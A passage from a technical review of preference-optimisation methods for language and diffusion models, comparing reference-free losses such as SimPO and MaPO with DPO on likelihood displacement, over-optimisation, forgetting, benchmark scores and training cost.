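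Other comparisons have the same weakness. *Linear-DPO* (2026) reports an HPS score of 28.7 for Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Li and colleagues report 27.1. *Linear-DPO* also reports that its own method outperforms both MaPO and Diffusion-DPO overall. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also includes MaPO as a baseline, and uses win rates on the same prompts as its main measure because they are considerably more robust than raw scores.

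In every SDXL test with full figures, MaPO has a better aesthetics score than Diffusion-DPO, and Diffusion-DPO has the better ImageReward score wherever researchers measured it. One possible reason is that MaPO's SFT term encourages a general shift in style, which benefits a score that ignores the prompt, such as aesthetics, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

How much the SFT term helps depends on how good the training images are compared with the model's own. Most of the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 come from an early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they are good examples for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 but of little use for training the final SDXL. In Fu and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from −0.05 to 0.66 and lowered that of SDXL from 0.90 to 0.85.

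MaPO scored only 0.33 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. That was better than Diffusion-DPO's 0.17, but half the score of MaPO's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term used alone. SFT also beat MaPO on the other four measures. The margin loss thus seems to have hurt performance on the weaker model while helping on the stronger one. But this MaPO result comes from a reimplementation by Fu and colleagues, so poor tuning could also explain it.

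Fu and colleagues' method, SDPO, keeps the reference model and reduces the dispreferred image's contribution to the update when it would harm the preferred image. Added to Diffusion-DPO, SDPO required almost no extra computation and beat MaPO on all five measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on all but aesthetics for SDXL. Fu and colleagues argue that MaPO controls the preferred image's absolute error less well because it gives that image a fixed weight and has no reference model.

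### Reference models in video generation

Dropping the reference model would save more memory in video generation, where memory often limits what developers can train. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes a large video model whose weights and optimiser alone take about 130 GB, even at reduced numerical precision. DPO adds a frozen model of the same size, and each training example consists of two videos. Reg-DPO nevertheless keeps the reference model and adds an SFT term. It manages memory through measures such as splitting the computation across GPUs and moving idle parts of the model out of GPU memory.

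*DiReCT* (2026) uses a loss that is partly reference-free. It trains a video generator by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a clean video. The loss pulls the prediction towards the velocity for the preferred video and pushes it away from the velocity for a dispreferred video that breaks the laws of physics. The second velocity can be computed in advance, so neither the trained model nor the reference model processes the dispreferred video during training. MaPO, by contrast, runs the trained model on both images.

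DiReCT still runs a reference model once per example, on the preferred video, to keep the trained model near its starting point. On a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, each update took only slightly longer than in supervised fine-tuning. Storing the dispreferred videos raised memory use by about 7 GB, or 31%, and preparing them took about 13 GPU-hours. However, the loss does not measure how likely the model is to generate the dispreferred video, so it contains no likelihood margin in the sense used for MaPO.

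A frozen reference model does not guarantee stable training for video either. In *SIPO* (2025), the video generator CogVideoX-2B had a quality score of 81.16 after 500 updates with Diffusion-DPO, but the score fell to 67.28 by 1,000 updates. Two modified versions of Diffusion-DPO stayed above 81.

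## How widening the gap goes wrong, and what holds it in check

A pairwise loss falls whenever the gap between two likelihoods widens, whatever else happens to the model. The gap can grow without limit, both outputs can become less likely, and the model can lose skills the pairs do not cover. The text can also get worse while the training objective keeps improving, a failure known as over-optimisation. DPO can fail in all these ways despite its reference model. A reference model protects better when it is used in a KL penalty on text the policy generates, but offline training on stored pairs has no such penalty.

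### Margins without a limit

Suppose annotators always prefer y_w to y_l. The Bradley-Terry probability σ(r_w − r_l) equals 1 only if the reward difference is infinite, so no finite difference maximises the likelihood of these votes. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) works out the consequence for DPO. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so an infinite reward difference gives y_l a probability of zero at any value of β, and the KL penalty in DPO's derivation no longer has any effect for this pair.

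Annotators rarely agree so completely, but small samples make it look as if they do. If 80% of annotators prefer y_w, three randomly chosen annotators will all vote for it 51% of the time. With one vote per pair, which is common in preference datasets, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

The margin can also go to infinity without y_w being likely. The loss approaches zero as the probability of y_l goes to zero, even if the probability of y_w is only one in a billion. This holds for both DPO and the reference-free loss, since the reference model only shifts each pair's margin by a constant.

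Real training stops well short of the optimum, partly because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin m grows. If plain gradient descent widens the margin in proportion to this weight, e^(βm) grows roughly linearly with the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to βm. But developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When the weights on all pairs shrink together, Adam cancels much of the reduction, and the learning rate and number of steps become the main limits on how far the margin grows.

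Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO):

(M − 1/(2τ))²

Here M is the policy's likelihood margin minus the reference model's, and τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target for M is 5, where the odds of y_w against y_l are about 148 times those under the reference model. If M exceeds the target, the loss rises again, so training reduces M. If 80% of annotators choose y_w, the target for the other 20% of labels is −5, and the average loss is lowest at M = 3. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that the minimiser of the DPO loss has no comparable tie to the reference model's log-ratios.

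IPO's target is finite because its objective uses preference probabilities directly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this objective as the policy's average chance of beating outputs from a fixed comparison distribution, minus a KL penalty. The objective behind DPO uses log-odds. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 in log-odds, nearly six times as much as an improvement from 50% to 60%, but less than a tenth as much in probability.

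The cap comes from the shape of the loss, so it does not require a reference model. ξ-DPO, the SimPO successor described earlier, also has a finite target. RLHF has a softer limit. Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise their reward models, which therefore underfit unanimous votes and produce finite rewards, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO and the reference-free losses skip the reward model, so they lose this protection.

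### How the preferred output loses probability

Suppose y_w and y_l both start with a log-likelihood of −20, and training moves y_w to −30 and y_l to −50. The margin grows by 20, which at β = 0.1 lowers both the DPO loss and the reference-free loss from 0.693 to 0.127. But y_w is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and the lost probability has gone to outputs outside the pair.

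A single small update shows when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the model's parameters. Both losses move the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes the log-likelihoods in proportion to

- ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l for y_w
- g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖² for y_l

The update changes the margin by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, but it makes y_w less likely whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². This is called gradient entanglement. The parameters that make y_l likely also support y_w, so lowering the likelihood of y_l also lowers that of y_w. A reference model cannot prevent this because it affects only the pair's weight, not the direction of the update.

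Length normalisation changes the direction of the update only when y_w and y_l differ in length. Since g_w · g_l is at most ‖g_w‖ · ‖g_l‖, the likelihood of y_w can fall only if g_l has a larger norm than g_w. Long outputs tend to have large gradients because their log-likelihoods sum over more tokens. Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4 and g_w · g_l is 6, so the likelihood of y_w falls under DPO. If y_l has twice as many tokens as y_w, SimPO's normalisation halves the relative size of g_l, which reduces the product from 6 to 3, and the likelihood of y_w rises.

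Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to a single prompt and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

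| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens of different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other forms of "yes", with different capitals or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, as in the other three rows. Researchers had earlier attributed the effect to limited model capacity, large datasets, long outputs or the fine-tuning stage. None of these is necessary, since the effect appears with one prompt and one token, and also in models that had not gone through that stage.

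Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's own fixed-length vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' vectors. The next table gives an invented two-dimensional example, in which the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. The difference between the two tokens' vectors is (1, −1), and the hidden embedding moves by that amount.

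| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 18 to about 133, which lowers the loss. But "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it also moves the model towards agreement, and "Yes" takes most of the probability.

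For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much a pair will displace y_w. Adding up the hidden embeddings at every token of an output gives H_w for the preferred output and H_l for the other. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a high score predicts a fall in the likelihood of y_w. Because the derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and describes only the direction of training at a single moment, Razin and colleagues tested the score in experiments. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points of the ranking and trained on each group separately. The likelihood of the preferred outputs fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring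 groups. Edit distance, which Pal and others had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls in likelihood.

In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred output was often longer than the preferred one, which fits the argument about gradient length. A length-normalised version of the score removes the influence of length.

These experiments used DPO and IPO, which both have a reference model. The core theory covers every loss that depends on the policy only through the likelihood margin, including the plain reference-free loss, and Razin and colleagues extend it to CPO and SimPO. SimPO's experiments found a related effect: raising the target margin lowered the average likelihood of preferred outputs. Nothing in this evidence suggests that dropping the reference model causes displacement or that keeping it prevents displacement.

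### Training to refuse can reduce refusals

Displacement matters most when the outputs that gain probability are dangerous. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model generated two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties.

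On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal such as helpfulness. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, as it did with "No" and "Never".

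Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

Three changes prevented the drop. The first was adding an SFT term. In the gradient example, where y_w falls because 4 is less than 6, an SFT term with CPO's usual settings (a weight of 1, β = 0.1, and a pair weight of 1/2) changes the sum to 1.05 · 4 − 0.05 · 6 = 3.9, so y_w rises. The second was training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again above that. The third was using answers from a varied set of other models, with human labels. The second and third changes both select pairs whose answers really differ.

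Losing the data that the filter removes is acceptable for a narrow task like this one, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether the filter improves general chat models. They also do not claim that displacement is usually harmful. DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to answers about as good as y_w.

Near-identical outputs also matter in mathematics. Meng and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2 = 4 paired with 2 + 2 = 5, where one token decides the label. They cite an earlier remedy that adds an SFT loss calibrated with the reference model. A frozen model is useful here as a record of how likely y_w was before training.

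More recently, Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, compare the policy with the reference model at every token of the dispreferred output. Their loss penalises tokens that the policy has made unusually likely, and the penalty grows during training. This addresses the weakness that Liu and colleagues found in comparing only whole outputs. Performance fell by 2.9% when a fifth of the preference labels were flipped, and training took about 5% more GPU time than DPO. However, the penalty only pushes the likelihood of y_l down further, and by itself it does not stop the likelihood of y_w from falling.

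### Forgetting and the size of the steps

Chat preference data contains little arithmetic, so a model can get worse at arithmetic without the loss increasing. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the SimPO paper's four main settings, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 |
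| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 |

DPO lost 8.3 points on average, IPO 9.0 and SimPO 11.0. SimPO's larger average loss comes from two settings, and in the other two it lost slightly less than DPO. The reference model may reduce forgetting a little, but it does not prevent it. Other abilities improved. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SimPO raised Llama-3-Base's score from 45.3 to 59.5, and DPO raised it to 53.5.

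The learning rate had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. After users of the released Llama 3 model complained about lost abilities, Meng and colleagues retrained it with smaller learning rates. Besides the results given in an earlier section, the full comparison includes MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It uses no worked examples in the prompts for either ability test.

| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
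|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ brings only a third of the gain in chat but nearly all of the loss in arithmetic, so the damage is far from proportional to the step size.

Some of the loss may come from a change in how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. With five examples in the prompt, the same released model scored 66.5 on MMLU, close to its 67.1 before training, but without examples it lost nearly 7 points. Arithmetic scores, however, fell under both protocols.

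The starting model also matters. Gemma 2 9B, which kept its arithmetic score in the earlier comparison, did so at all three learning rates tested, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Its preference data followed the same recipe as Llama's, and Meng and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

Meng and colleagues also measured how far training moved the policy from its starting point, using the log-ratio between the two models on held-out preferred outputs. The distance stayed fairly small for SimPO even though its loss contains no reference model. Raising β reduced it for both SimPO and DPO, more sharply for DPO. In SimPO, a larger β shrinks the per-token gap γ/β, so pairs lose their influence on training earlier. But for Mistral-Base, smaller β values gave better chat scores despite the greater distance. They suggest that a weak starting model is not worth staying close to.

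The SimPO paper attributes the small distance between the trained model and its starting point to low learning rates, varied prompts and the general robustness of large models. Preference training used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning. It made a single pass over the data in batches of 128, or about 500 updates for UltraFeedback.

### Over-optimisation in online training

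The methods so far use pairs that are fixed before training. Online training instead generates new outputs as the policy changes and scores them with a reward model, so any output that the reward model overrates can become more common with every update. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy derivation can replace a KL penalty in this setting.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO. For each output, the quantity that training maximised was one of

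- KL penalty: r(x, y) − β(log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x))
- entropy bonus: r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y | x)

GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting summaries against human-written ones. With the KL penalty, training was stable for all three model sizes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, all three models over-optimised, two at the same rate and the 2.8-billion-parameter model at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸. That model did not beat its fine-tuned starting point at any of the six bonus strengths tested.

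The two other sizes trained stably at 10⁻⁷. The stability must have come from the smaller steps rather than the entropy bonus, because the 1-billion-parameter model did equally well with the bonus set to zero. The bonus shrank over time in that model's stable runs and grew in the over-optimised ones.

An example shows the asymmetry between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. With β = 0.05, if a 50-token summary has a log-likelihood of −50 under both the policy and the reference model, the KL penalty is zero and the entropy bonus is 0.05. If the policy then drifts and writes 50 tokens of strange text, with a log-likelihood of −150 under the policy and −300 under the reference model, the KL penalty subtracts 7.5 from the reward. The entropy bonus adds 0.15, three times as much as for the ordinary summary.

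Çağatan and Akgün describe this as a restoring force that the KL penalty has and the entropy bonus lacks. The entropy bonus does exert a pull, but towards the random text described earlier.

Measurements during training support this account. The distance between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded under the KL penalty but kept increasing under the entropy bonus, despite the lower learning rates. Reinforcement learning software usually clips updates so that probabilities cannot change too much at once. Tightening the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001, which was tried only on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, did not prevent the drift or the eventual collapse. The total distance from the starting model was a poor warning sign, because the middle-sized model severely over-optimised at a distance that the smallest and largest models tolerated.

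To check whether the entropy term caused the problem, they reversed its sign, so that training favoured predictable text, and changed nothing else. On the 1-billion-parameter model, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 prevented over-optimisation at 10⁻⁶, and at 0.05 the summaries were about as good as with the KL penalty. No coefficient worked on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where small ones stalled learning and large ones led to over-optimisation. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern, with the smallest coefficient too weak and the large ones stalling learning. The sign of the term therefore matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

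Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so chance may explain the odd ordering of the three sizes. The evidence for the collapse of the 2.8-billion-parameter model is stronger, because the runs at six different strengths serve as partial repeats. All the runs used one summarisation task and models that are small by current standards. An attempt to add a dialogue dataset failed because even DPO did not beat its starting model there.

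### Over-optimisation without new samples

DPO can over-optimise too, even though the model generates no outputs during training. Çağatan and Akgün cite a 2024 study by Rafailov, Chittepu and others, who found that DPO and IPO models deteriorate as they move further from the starting model, much as RLHF models do, and that this can begin within the first pass over the data. IPO models deteriorated despite IPO's finite target for the gap between two outputs, which does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

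Çağatan and Akgün also ran SimPO offline, with Pythia 1B on the same summarisation data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimised at every target margin from 0 to 2. Output likelihoods fell extremely low, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO worked well at a lower learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

This is the most direct evidence that a reference model in the loss makes training more tolerant of large steps. DPO's per-pair targets may explain it, since they let the gradient from misranked pairs shrink sooner than SimPO's constant target does. The result may not carry over to stronger models. Çağatan and Akgün note that one SimPO recipe for Llama 3 uses a higher learning rate than DPO.

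Another option is to penalise departures from the reference model more heavily. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a version of DPO that uses the χ² divergence in place of KL and is provably robust to over-optimisation. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's outputs, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. For an output that has become 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 10 and the ratio is 22,000, so χ² penalises rare but extreme changes far more heavily. However, Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce the published results.

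### What each safeguard limits

Small learning rates and short runs limit how much the model can change in any direction. They protect arithmetic and unseen outputs without targeting either, but they also slow preference learning, which is why the safest runs in the learning-rate table have the lowest chat scores.

Early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as a way to curb overfitting, limits the same thing but uses data to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, whereas the earlier Mistral recipe kept the last one because its developers saw no harm from overfitting. At β = 0.1, AlpacaEval 2 scores were slightly higher with the selected checkpoint than with the earlier recipe (14.0 versus 13.4 for Mistral, and 9.4 versus 9.2 for Tulu 2). Held-out loss is an incomplete guide, since it measures the gap between two outputs and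 can keep improving while both lose probability.

Sampling fresh pairs from the current policy lets annotators see and reject outputs that have gained probability. If training on "No" over "Never" has made "Yes" common, "Yes" will appear in the next round and annotators can reject it. How well this works depends on the judge. The online Pythia runs used fresh outputs at every step and still collapsed, because a fixed reward model scored them. Answers sampled from one model also tend to be similar, and in the refusal experiment the model's own answers caused the displacement.

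An SFT term keeps the likelihood of each prompt's preferred output from falling too far. This stopped the fall in refusals, but the term doesn't help preserve skills that the preferred outputs don't demonstrate. It has also lowered win rates in chat training, as an earlier section showed.

An explicit KL term limits changes in the policy's distribution. If the developer estimates the term on the policy's own samples, that limit extends to outputs that no annotator compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) introduces MPO, which adds a KL term to an offline loss and estimates it from existing data. After training on a dialogue dataset, MPO kept its accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while DPO and IPO lost accuracy on all three. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, saw HellaSwag scores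 generally rise after training on the more varied UltraFeedback prompts, so broader data can provide some of the same protection. Estimating the KL term on the policy's own samples protects more widely, but it requires generating text during training and using a second model to score that text, both of which reference-free offline losses avoid.

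## Measured quality and cost against DPO

Most of the evidence on whether removing the reference model helps in practice comes from comparisons of DPO with SimPO. SimPO usually scores higher on chat benchmarks that correct for answer length. When the preference labels come from a stronger reward model, its lead is much smaller without that correction. DPO has scored slightly higher in tests of mathematics and of a broad mix of abilities. SimPO saves some time and memory, but developers can get most of the same savings with DPO.

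### The 2024 comparison

Meng and colleagues compared the two losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in the Base and Instruct versions described earlier. GPT-4 models judged each answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and one from an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in per cent, with DPO first and SimPO second.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
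|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 20.8 | 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 / 32.1 | 24.9 / 34.8 | 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 / 22.0 | 15.5 / 20.3 | 15.9 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 / 44.7 | 37.9 / 40.5 | 32.6 / 33.8 |

SimPO leads in every cell, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the length-controlled measure. Its smallest lead, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO). On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, in which the judge rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.3.

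The hyperparameter search gave SimPO more chances to score well than DPO. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for each method, plus three values of β for DPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. A full grid would contain 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO, and the best of 48 scores tends to be higher than the best of 12 by luck alone. If all the combinations were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the larger grid would give SimPO an advantage of about 0.8 points on average, which is too little to explain the gaps in the table.

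The range of β values searched may have held DPO back more. The lowest value Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best DPO results at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. But Liu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B did worse at 0.005 than at 0.01. The best value evidently depends on the rest of the training setup, so it is hard to say how much a wider search would have helped DPO.

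### Better labels and stronger models

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with preference labels from ArmoRM instead of the weaker PairRM. The better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points to 48.2% and SimPO's by 9.0 points to 53.7%. Both gains were larger than the difference between the two methods.

The raw win rates were now identical, at 47.5%, but the length-controlled gap had grown slightly, from 4.4 to 5.5 points. The two measures disagree because SimPO's answers were 11% shorter on average, and the length correction adjusts for this in SimPO's favour. The correction is well supported, since Liu and colleagues note that length-controlled scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. But that figure describes the ranking of many different models, and it doesn't guarantee that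 a 5-point gap between two similar ones reflects what people prefer.

The SimPO model that scored 53.7% also lost much of its arithmetic ability. The SimPO run with a lower learning rate kept nearly all of it but scored 44.6%, below DPO's 48.2%. But the DPO model had lost about as much arithmetic ability as the 53.7% model, so SimPO gave the better length-controlled chat score for a similar loss. Meng and colleagues report the effect of lower learning rates only for SimPO, so we can't tell which method offers the better compromise for a developer who wants to preserve arithmetic.

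Neither method harmed Gemma 2 9B. The table compares DPO with the SimPO model that Meng and colleagues released.

| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

SimPO keeps a 4.6-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and has practically none elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on model responses, the SimPO model ranked 25th in September 2024, ahead of the original Gemma model at 36th. But Meng and colleagues entered only their best model, so the ranking doesn't show whether a DPO model would have done as well.

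### Repeat tests on the same chat data

Other groups have since compared the two losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM labels. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the SimPO paper's settings in *IRPO*. Sun and colleagues used both losses as baselines for γ-PO, as did Zhao and colleagues for RainbowPO. Each cell again lists the DPO result first.

| Source | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
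|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 48.2 / 53.7 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 35.2 / 36.5 |
| Jang and colleagues | 46.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 45.7 | 36.0 / 37.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 46.8 / 54.3 | 42.7 / 46.6 | 32.7 / 31.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass over the data | 38.0 / 48.0 | 37.4 / 41.2 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, three passes | 43.7 / 48.4 | 43.9 / 44.6 | – |

SimPO leads DPO on the length-controlled measure in all five rows, by 4 to 10 points. Without length control, its lead ranges from zero to about 4 points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scores about a point above or below DPO.

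The last two rows show that two more passes over the data, with some retuning, raised DPO's length-controlled score by 5.7 points but SimPO's by only 0.4. A comparison after one pass therefore overstates SimPO's strength relative to DPO, unless the developer can run only one pass.

The comparison also depends on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge the same answers, SimPO's length-controlled lead after three passes was only 0.8 points (60.9% against 60.1%), and DPO had the higher raw win rate (58.2% against 56.5%).

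Jang and colleagues also report results on a style-controlled version of Arena-Hard, which corrects for formatting as well as length. SimPO beat DPO by 0.3 and 1.0 points in the two Llama settings and by 1.7 points on Mistral-Instruct. On Mistral-Base, the weakest starting model, it won by 7.4 points (18.9% against 11.5%). This fits the suggestion by Meng and colleagues that it isn't worth keeping the trained model close to a weak starting model.

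These results don't show that reference-free losses in general beat DPO. ORPO had seemed to do so because it scored 14.7 on the length-controlled measure, compared with 13.4 for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained using DPO with β = 0.1. But Liu and colleagues raised DPO's score to 16.3 by lowering β to 0.01. In the one-pass tests by Zhao and colleagues, CPO scored 31.9% and ORPO 22.9%, both below DPO's 38.0%.

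Methods that keep part of the reference model can also beat SimPO. RainbowPO combines length normalisation with the blended targets described earlier, and rescales each pair by the reference model's uncertainty about it. It scored 51.7% after three passes, 3.3 points above SimPO. After one pass the two were almost level, at 48.1% and 48.0%.

### Summarisation and mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses on several tasks and concluded that, once tuned, the others do about as well as DPO or worse. In summarisation, for example, the DPO-trained model's summary beat the reference summary in 91.2% of 500 cases judged by GPT-4o, compared with 91.6% for SimPO, a difference of two summaries.

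The chat results are less clear-cut than the conclusion. On Llama 3.1 8B, the hyperparameter search for DPO covered three learning rates, while SimPO's used one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β. On Mistral 7B, SimPO's search was more thorough, and it had the best Arena-Hard score of all eight losses.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. A program can check the final answers, so the experiments didn't need a judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

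| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| DPO | 83.0 | 50.1 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 78.9 | 48.4 | 28.9 |

Both losses greatly improved the model's mathematics, so the damage in the chat experiments depends on what the preference pairs contain and is not inherent to either loss. DPO's average lead of 1.3 points is several times the variation between random seeds, which was 0.3 to 0.4 points. However, SimPO did best at β = 20, the highest value in its search, and might have improved further at higher values.

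### What open training recipes use

Developers who publish complete training recipes usually want a model that is good at many things, so a chat benchmark matters less to them. Tülu 3, a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model. The institute's later OLMo 3 models also use DPO.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a direct test on the fine-tuned Tülu 3 checkpoint with 8 billion parameters. The preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The researchers tried 32 combinations of settings for SimPO.

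| Benchmark | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 63.4 | 62.4 |

SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points over the model before preference training, but DPO raised it by a point more. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, this agrees with what Lambert and colleagues found when they developed Tülu 3.

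About 70% of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, although SimPO normally leads on that benchmark. On the other ten benchmarks, the two losses differ by an average of only 0.3 points. One possible reason for the AlpacaEval 2 result is that SimPO's learning rates here ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The highest of these equals the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried, and lower learning rates reduced SimPO's chat scores in their experiments. Another possible reason is that the pairs came from other models, whereas in the Instruct settings of the SimPO paper the model being trained generated its own.

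DPO's popularity is probably due partly to habit. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, describes DPO as the most widely adopted preference method and uses it for all its comparisons. It cites DPO's simplicity and efficiency, and the many open datasets of preference pairs. These are good reasons to choose DPO over reinforcement learning, but they apply equally to SimPO, which trains on the same pairs and has a simpler loss.

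### Time and memory

Meng and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to train Llama-3-Base with each loss on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO needed about 20% less time and about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO. Both savings are smaller than the half one might expect from using one model instead of DPO's two.

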